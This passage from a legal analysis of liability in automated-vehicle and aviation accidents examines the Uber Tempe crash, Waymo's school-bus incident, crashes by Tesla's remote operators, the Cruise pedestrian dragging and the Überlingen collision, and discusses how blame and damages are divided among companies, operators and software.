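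It would also matter whether McGee knew that the car would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The dashboard message about braking helps Tesla, since it appeared more than a minute before the crash. But it was only a visual message about the cruise control, and McGee still believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A spoken warning that the car would not brake for anything while his foot was on the pedal would have made his choice much better informed and left him little excuse for looking away.

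The driver's reason for intervening is just as important. A driver who floors the accelerator to impress a passenger has made an independent choice. But if the car suddenly slows for no reason on a fast road and the driver accelerates to avoid being hit by the lorry behind, a court would probably treat the override as a normal response to a danger created by the car's fault, even if the driver pressed too hard.

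Finally, the answer depends on which defect the victim alleges. If the complaint is that the system lets drivers stop paying attention, an alert driver's deliberate full acceleration has little to do with that defect, and the override could well be a superseding cause. If the complaint is that the car lacked a safeguard against accelerating into a brick wall, the manufacturer can hardly use the driver's acceleration as an excuse, because the safeguard should have dealt with it. The victim would still have to prove that leaving the safeguard out was a defect. The manual for McGee's 2019 car already described a feature that reduced acceleration when the car detected an object directly ahead, though Tesla warned drivers not to depend on it. Tesla could reply that drivers sometimes need full power to escape danger, and that preventing them from using it can also kill people.

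## Uber and Waymo: employees who supervise a self-driving car

George McGee owned his Tesla and drove it for his own purposes, but a company that tests or runs self-driving cars usually pays people to supervise them, either from the driver's seat or remotely. These supervisors can fail by not stepping in or by stepping in wrongly. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking down. In Texas in 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up children, after a remote worker had wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. Remote drivers also crashed three Tesla robotaxis between July 2025 and May 2026. Each company had developed the driving system and was running the car, so a victim would not have had to choose between a developer and a deployer.

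### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take control in an emergency.

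The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What else happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar makes the first detection |
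| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
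| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

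The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software did not predict her path correctly. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the type. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore lost the record of her movement across the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators for such crossings, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

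Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not tell her the delay had begun. If the car could still avoid a collision after the delay by braking within the system's limits, it would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

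Removing the delay alone might not have prevented the collision, because Uber also limited how hard the system could brake, to 0.71 g when the car could manage about 0.92 g, and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking within those limits as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 miles per hour or more. Immediate full braking might have stopped the car just in time.

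The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, both able to detect pedestrians. They switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its emergency brake avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

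While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account with a video service was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. When police tested visibility at the same hour four days later, an officer in the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. Herzberg had been about 350 feet away when the radar first detected her.

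About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The alert before the crash, however, came only a fifth of a second before impact.

### Probation for the operator, no charges for Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which methamphetamine may have impaired. The NTSB does not assign liability, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

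The prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the charging decision to Yavapai County. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the collision probably did not show the scene accurately.

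Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to CKOM. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that the court could treat the conviction as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her lawyer Albert Jaynes Morrison argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes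 on the road.

Brady's argument is a good reason to convict Vasquez but not to clear Uber, since two parties can be at fault for the same death. Polk did not explain her decision, so we cannot tell whether she thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, that its failings were too minor to be criminal, or that she could not prove them.

### Had the duty passed to Vasquez?

Vasquez clearly owed Herzberg a duty of care. Arizona law required drivers to take care around pedestrians and forbade them to watch video, and Uber was paying Vasquez to prevent this kind of accident. But her duty would relieve Uber of liability only if Uber's own duty had shifted to her under the exception in section 452 of the Restatement (Second).

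Uber had some good arguments for shifting responsibility to the operator, whose job was defined more clearly than in most handovers. It had given her at least three weeks of training, and its operator training included practice with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber banned phones, and she could take control immediately by steering or braking.

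However, section 452 also directs courts to consider how likely the other person is to take care, and Uber had reason to doubt that its operators would. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban on video from driver-facing cameras. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber usually reviewed the video only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

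In autumn 2017, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car. That person had monitored the car's path and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber said that a new tablet made logging simple enough for one person and that having one operator per car let it run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard.

Uber also kept control of most of the things that could have prevented the crash, including the software, the limits on braking, the Volvo's safety systems and the number of people in the car. Vasquez could steer and brake and had a few seconds to act, while the township that took over from the farmer in *Braun* had authority over the road and a month to notice its mistake. Removing the other safeguards was careless partly because an operator might be inattentive, so Uber could hardly treat Vasquez's inattention as an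 outside event. The better view is that Uber and Vasquez both had a duty to prevent the crash and both failed to meet it.

Uber's later changes show that better precautions were available. The company removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo's emergency brake on, made the software remember an object's earlier positions and returned to two operators per car. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. American courts generally do not let claimants use later improvements to prove earlier negligence, but they may admit evidence of them if the defendant disputes that the precaution was feasible.

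### Moral crumple zones and liability sponges

Some scholars argue that people like Vasquez take blame that belongs to the system around them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can wrongly hold a human operator responsible for an automated system that the operator had limited control over. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish also calls a person who absorbs blame in this way a "liability sponge".

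One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators wrongly concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, though the plant's design and poor maintenance had left the operators with misleading information.

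Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots let the aircraft stall. Elish points out that, under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot appears to have failed.

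She does not claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had traced them to the manufacturer. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

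Elish's concept concerns people with limited control, so it fits Vasquez less well than it fits the reactor operators, who had misleading instruments. Uber employed Vasquez to watch for hazards that its software might miss. She had a clear view of the road and a working brake, which gave her enough control to save Herzberg's life.

Although Vasquez was at fault, Uber may still have been wrong to rely on her. After reviewing research on how people monitor automation, the NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People become less likely to notice a failure as failures become rarer, and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. With 254 operators in Tempe, Uber could expect some to stop paying attention, even if it could not tell which. Each of those operators might deserve blame, but Uber would still need a safeguard for their lapses.

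Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that Vasquez became a liability sponge who "absolved the failures of the automation design". This fairly describes the criminal case, in which she was the only defendant. It is too strong for the affair as a whole, because the NTSB criticised Uber at length and Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reports. Elish says her article is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though she thinks such perceptions can influence liability.

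### A wrong answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way and, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

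Nobody crashed. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped. In March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the cause and had not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer.

The agent was only part of the problem. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars, after federal regulators opened an inquiry into its cars passing school buses. Austin's school district counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars around its buses, according to School Bus Fleet, and the violations continued after the recall. Audacy reports that the NTSB was also investigating another violation, which happened on 25 March.

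In January the car had already stopped, and it moved off only after a human agent made a mistake. If it had then hit a child, Waymo would have struggled to argue that the agent's answer was a superseding cause, even if the agent had worked for an independent company. Waymo had designed the car to request human help in interpreting its surroundings, and anyone who relies on such help must expect some answers to be wrong. The car was also stopped safely while it waited, so no emergency would have excused a hasty decision by the software or the agent.

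Waymo's description of its remote agents would make this defence harder to sustain. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that the agents do not drive the cars but offer guidance that the software can accept or reject. The agent's "No" was therefore advice, and the software made the final decision to accept it while the bus's lights were flashing in front of the car.

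### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla lets its remote operators drive. Electrek found three crashes under remote control in the reports Tesla must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In July 2025, a safety monitor in an Austin robotaxi asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour after its safety monitor asked for help with navigation. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

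In May 2026, a Tesla robotaxi in Houston stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to leave. It moved onto a grassy slope during the rescue, and a remote operator then drove it into a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. The crash caused minor damage and no injuries. Tesla recorded the driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which it had not done in any earlier crash report.

Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision, which is expected because the reports cover only collisions. Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of their interventions end in a crash.

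These interventions were overrides, and the operators seem to have had time to think, since two of the cars were stuck and the third needed only directions. If an independent company had employed the operators, Tesla could have compared them to the captain of the *Exxon Houston*, who made a new mistake after his ship had reached safety. The argument would be weaker for the tree stump than for the fence, because Tesla's software had left the Houston car in a place where it needed rescuing, and an operator who sees the ground only through cameras may well miss an obstacle hidden in the grass.

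Waymo's tool for moving a stuck car is more restricted. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at fixed angles, and Waymo says they have done this only in training. A similar speed limit would have made both of Tesla's Austin crashes less severe, though the car in Houston was already going that slowly.

### When the same company employs the interrupter

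Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for harm that its employees negligently cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Herzberg's family could therefore have sought damages from Uber for the software, for Vasquez's inattention or for both. Uber would still have had to pay for Vasquez's negligence even if it had persuaded a court that its own duty had shifted entirely to her.

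Employers are often liable for careless work even when the employee was doing something personal at the same time, so Uber might not have escaped liability by objecting that watching television was not part of Vasquez's job. In *Century Insurance v Northern Ireland Road Transport Board* (1942), a tanker driver delivering petrol to a garage lit a cigarette and threw the match on the floor. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the resulting fire because he had been careless in how he did his work. Vasquez was likewise supervising the car, though very badly, when it hit Herzberg.

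If a jury had valued the family's loss at $10 million and found Vasquez 50 per cent responsible, Uber 35 per cent and Herzberg 15 per cent, the family could have collected $8.5 million from Uber. Arizona normally makes each defendant pay only its own share, but its statute also makes a defendant liable for the share of its agent or servant. The amount would have been the same if the jury had put 80 per cent on Vasquez and 5 per cent on Uber, because only Herzberg's share would have reduced it.

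A human mistake can also make the victim's case easier to prove. A family would need Uber's records and expert witnesses to show that its classification software was defective, but a jury can easily understand video of an operator looking down. A child hit by the Waymo car in Austin could have relied on the agent's one-word answer. The company may even prefer this kind of case, because a finding that one employee was careless casts less doubt on the rest of its fleet than a finding that the software was defective.

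The division of blame still matters for punitive damages. Many states allow them against an employer only if its managers took part in the misconduct, approved it or were reckless in employing the person responsible. A jury might not punish Uber for Vasquez's decision to look at her phone, but it could consider the company's decisions to remove the second operator and to review so little video.

Criminal law usually requires separate proof against the company and the employee. Prosecutors could still charge Vasquez after Uber settled, and her guilty plea did not establish any guilt on Uber's part. Uber also suspended her after the crash and laid her off two months later when it closed its Tempe operation.

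An employer that has paid the victim can sometimes try to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers compensated the father, then sued the son in the company's name and won. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. Suing a safety driver would rarely be worthwhile, since few could pay millions of dollars.

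The largest exception for victims is work done by independent contractors. A company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence unless it controls how the contractor does the work or has a duty that the law does not let it delegate. Some newer statutes avoid the issue by naming the responsible party in advance. Without such a statute, if an independent staffing firm had employed Vasquez and Uber had not controlled her work, Uber would have owed $3.5 million under the first verdict. The family would have had to seek the other $5 million from the staffing firm, and would have lost whatever that firm and its insurer could not pay.

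## Cruise: a car's own safety manoeuvre injures a pedestrian

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. The robotaxi's own software had interrupted its trip, whereas Uber and Waymo relied on people to interrupt their cars. Two vehicles had injured her within twelve seconds, so a court would have had to decide how far the first driver was responsible for the injuries the robotaxi added.

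### Twelve seconds at Fifth and Market

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyse the crash. It filed a redacted copy of Exponent's review with a state regulator, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials (Cruise, 2024). Most of the speeds and timings in this section come from Exponent's review.

At 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan Sentra. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. A woman stepped into the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof, then landed face down in the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

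When she landed, the robotaxi was 21.5 feet from the point where it would hit her, travelling at 18.4 miles per hour. It sped up slightly before the software ordered it to brake about half a second later, and it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and stayed still for about a twentieth of a second.

By then the software had detected a collision and chosen a response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would either stay where it was or pull over, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before it. The car's lidar, a laser distance sensor, had picked up only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact instead of a frontal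 one, and chose a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept that position and moved the car on.

The car reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement enough to make a wheel spin. The software registered the resulting mismatch between the wheels as a wheel fault, which triggered a response 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that without that response the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

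Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Mathews (2024) reports in *Fortune* that investigators never established exactly what the staff saw. Even an alert operator would have had only a few seconds to understand the scene, far too little time for Cruise's duty to pass to them.

### Dividing the injuries

Exponent studied how the car behaved but did not determine which injuries happened at which moment, so any attempt to do that has to start from the physical evidence.

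| Stage | What happened to her | Who might be liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First impact | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her onto the road | The Nissan's driver |
| Second impact | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and a wheel ran over her | The Nissan's driver, and Cruise if the car should have slowed or braked earlier |
| Dragging | The robotaxi pulled her about 20 feet and stopped with a tyre on her leg | Cruise, and the Nissan's driver unless the manoeuvre was a superseding cause |

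A contractor for Cruise found blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi stopped, and photographed a trail of blood on the street. A doctor could probably attribute torn skin to the dragging, but the cause of a broken leg would be much harder to determine, because it could have been the Nissan, the fall, the wheel or the final stop.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman has no doubt that it made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. The trail of blood and skin supports his view, though it can't show what share of her injuries came from the dragging.

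### When a later actor makes an injury worse

A person who negligently injures someone is generally also liable for further harm that the injury exposes them to. Under section 457 of the Restatement (Second), this includes harm from normal medical treatment, even if the doctor is careless. Courts commonly apply the same reasoning when a driver knocks someone down in the road and a second driver runs over them.

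The second driver is liable only for the harm they added, because they did not cause the injuries the victim already had. But this limit helps them only if a court can separate the new injuries from the earlier ones. Section 433A allows a court to divide damages when the harms are distinct or when there is a reasonable basis for working out how much each cause contributed. Section 433B puts the burden of proving this on the defendant who wants the division. In *Maddux v. Donaldson* (1961), two cars hit the same family's car one after the other, and Michigan's highest court held that each driver could be liable for the whole harm if the jury could not separate the injuries.

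The English case *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1988) closely resembles the San Francisco crash. A man walked onto a pedestrian crossing against the lights, and a car threw him into the path of another. The collisions paralysed him, but nobody could prove which impact had damaged his spine. The Court of Appeal held both drivers liable for the paralysis, and the House of Lords agreed that he should recover half his damages because he was as much to blame as the two drivers together. Later English rulings have narrowed the Court of Appeal's approach to causation, so a second driver today might have a better chance of escaping liability for an injury that nobody could trace to a particular impact.

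American product law has a similar rule for cars that make a crash worse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on collision pushed the steering column into the driver. A federal appeals court held that a manufacturer could be liable for the injuries its design added, even though the design had not caused the collision. Cruise could not have avoided liability for the dragging merely by showing that the Nissan's driver hit the pedestrian first. Courts disagree, however, about whether the victim or the manufacturer must prove which injuries the design added.

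### Who was responsible for what

Cruise was not involved in the first impact. The police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and found the driver "most at fault". In California, crossing against the signal would reduce the pedestrian's damages but not end her claim.

Cruise's responsibility for the second impact is less clear. Exponent estimated that a driver who expected trouble would need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react and at least another 1.1 to stop, but the woman had been in the robotaxi's lane for only 0.78 seconds. A reasonable human driver would therefore probably have hit her too. But Exponent also calculated that the car would have missed her if its software had ordered it to brake as soon as she landed. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan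 hitting her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so software that ordered full braking then would have had two seconds to spare.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier. It gained about 8 miles per hour in the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other necessary care. He also objects that Exponent sometimes compares the car to a highly capable robot and sometimes to an ordinary person. The choice could decide a lawsuit, because Cruise might not be liable for the second impact if a court judged the car as it would judge a human driver. But if the court asked whether a better design was feasible, the victim could use Exponent's braking calculation against Cruise.

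The case against Cruise is strongest on the dragging of the pedestrian. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise wrote the software and operated the car, so responsibility for this interruption could not pass to anyone outside the company.

Cruise also could not easily have called the Nissan driver's conduct a superseding cause. That conduct came before the pullover, and a superseding cause must come after the defendant's wrong. Cruise could reply that its wrong, if any, was a design decision made long before that night. But software that decides what to do after a collision is needed only once a collision has happened. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have occurred "but for" the Nissan's driver, which is true but establishes only that the driver was a factual cause.

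The Nissan's driver would have a better argument that the pullover was a superseding cause of the dragging, because the robotaxi had stopped and then did something no attentive driver would have done. Section 447, however, makes allowance for ordinary negligence in response to a danger that the first wrongdoer created. The robotaxi had been still for only a twentieth of a second, in an emergency the Nissan's driver had caused, and the harm was of a kind risked by hitting a pedestrian in traffic. The *Exxon Houston*, by contrast, was already out of danger when her captain made his mistake. A court would probably hold the Nissan's driver liable for all three stages and consider Cruise's error when setting each party's percentage of fault.

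Three weeks after the crash, the police had still not caught the driver, so Cruise was the obvious source of compensation. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury had awarded $4 million for economic losses and $6 million for pain and suffering, and had put 60 per cent of the fault on the Nissan's driver, 30 per cent on Cruise and 10 per cent on the pedestrian. If nobody could tell which car caused which injuries, she could have collected $5.4 million from Cruise, made up of $3.6 million for economic losses, after deducting her own 10 per cent share, and $1.8 million for pain and suffering. If Cruise had proved that the Nissan's impact alone caused a quarter of each loss, it would have owed $4.05 million with the same division of fault.

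### Choosing a safe state

Cruise designed the pullover as a safety measure, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. Stopping other machines can also be dangerous. The red button on an escalator cuts the power and usually ends the danger, though the jolt may throw riders off balance. A chemical reactor can keep producing heat after the power goes off, and if the cooling pumps have stopped too, it may explode. Its operators have to shut off the supply of chemicals first and keep the cooling running until the reaction dies down. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) calls the escalator's power cut a simple stop and the reactor procedure a sequenced shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically after an earthquake, but the tsunami then cut the power to their cooling systems, and fuel that was still producing heat melted.

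Cruise's sequence was to brake and then clear the lane. The company said that California required its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, in a statement reproduced in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023). Koopman points out that, despite its name, this engineering term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It doesn't mean that moving the car to reach that condition is safe. European law will raise the same problem, since it requires high-risk AI systems to be able to stop in a "safe state".

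Koopman suspects that criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly. He thinks that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help and move only once it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it. Waiting could get someone killed on a fast, dark motorway, but in this case, on a city street with a 25-mile-per-hour limit, it would mostly have delayed traffic.

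Before letting a car move after a crash, a developer therefore needs to know what happens if the software is wrong. Cruise's software wrongly moved the car and dragged a person along the road, whereas wrongly keeping it still would have meant that other drivers had to go round it. The software had been tracking a pedestrian seconds earlier, lost her, and then detected an impact. That was enough reason to keep the car still, whichever side the impact seemed to be on.

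The car would still have been a danger to the pedestrian if it had stayed where it was, because she was already underneath it. After the final stop, emergency crews asked the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. A developer also has to give rescuers a way to prevent a stopped system from moving again.

Within a month Cruise had written an update that would have kept the car stationary, and it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that a similar failure with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That rarity helps Cruise's defence somewhat, but a court would require Cruise to have foreseen only that a person might be under a car that had just hit something, not that a pedestrian would be thrown off a Nissan.

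### Paying for the injury and for the silence

Cruise settled with the pedestrian for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews. The settlement did not establish who was at fault or how much of her injury came from each stage. Cruise also paid three penalties, all for how it reported the crash.

| Payment | Amount | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million to $12 million, as reported | Her injuries |
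| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1,500,000 | Crash reports that omitted the dragging |
| Federal criminal fine | $500,000 | Providing a false record to federal investigators |

The day after the crash, a Cruise manager told Kong, an analyst at the commission, that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. He did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 Cruise employees knew about by then. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the commission's penalty was the maximum allowed, $7,500 a day. The federal safety regulator's $1.5 million penalty was part of a consent order. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise maintained in that order that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith.

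Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Employees had planned to rely on a full video of the crash to inform them, but internet problems disrupted several of the meetings. Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a three-year agreement under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

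The omission could also have distorted how liability was divided. Without the last seconds of video, the Nissan's driver would have looked responsible for nearly all of the woman's injuries, and the woman might not have known that she had a strong claim against Cruise.

On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of the manoeuvre itself. It cited both the danger to the public and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise soon withdrew its fleet nationwide. In January 2025 the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) attributes the closure to the recall, which was meant to fix the cars' behaviour after a collision, and to Cruise no longer having any cars on the road.

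## Überlingen and the Boeing 737 MAX: crews and automation in conflict

The Cruise robotaxi was empty, so nobody inside could override its software. Airline pilots share control with automation throughout a flight, and investigators and courts have had to work out who was responsible when the two conflicted. Above the German town of Überlingen in 2002, an air traffic controller ordered a crew to descend while the plane's collision-avoidance system signaled a climb. The crew obeyed the controller, and their plane hit another aircraft. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, pilots repeatedly countered the flight-control software, but it kept pushing the nose back down.

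### The last fifty seconds

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M of Bashkirian Airlines was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, 52 of them children. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo north. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes, because the Swiss company Skyguide managed that part of German airspace.

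Each aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. TCAS first warns the crew that another aircraft is close. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend", but the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

The German air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the sequence from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

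| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Starts ordering the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The pilot starts to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, which the pilot begins about two seconds later | |
| 33 | A copilot points out the climb command; the instructor in charge answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
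| 29 | | | Repeats the order, which the Tupolev crew acknowledges |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not take in the report |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb; the copilot points it out again | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Following either the controller or TCAS would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have kept the aircraft apart if TCAS had not reacted. If the Tupolev had climbed as its TCAS commanded, it would have moved away from the descending Boeing.

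The controller could not know that the Boeing was also descending. TCAS did not transmit its commands to the ground, so he depended on a radio report from the crew. That report was delayed, first because the copilot had gone to the lavatory just before the first warning, leaving the captain to fly alone, and then because the frequency was busy. It came 23 seconds after the command and overlapped with a call from a delayed Airbus that the controller was handling on another frequency at the next desk. He had seen the Tupolev start to descend and believed he had solved the problem. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

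TCAS can reverse its commands partway through a manoeuvre, but its designers restricted reversals because pilots would stop trusting a system that kept changing its commands. Among other conditions, the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost together and never met the conditions.

### Rules that did not settle who came first

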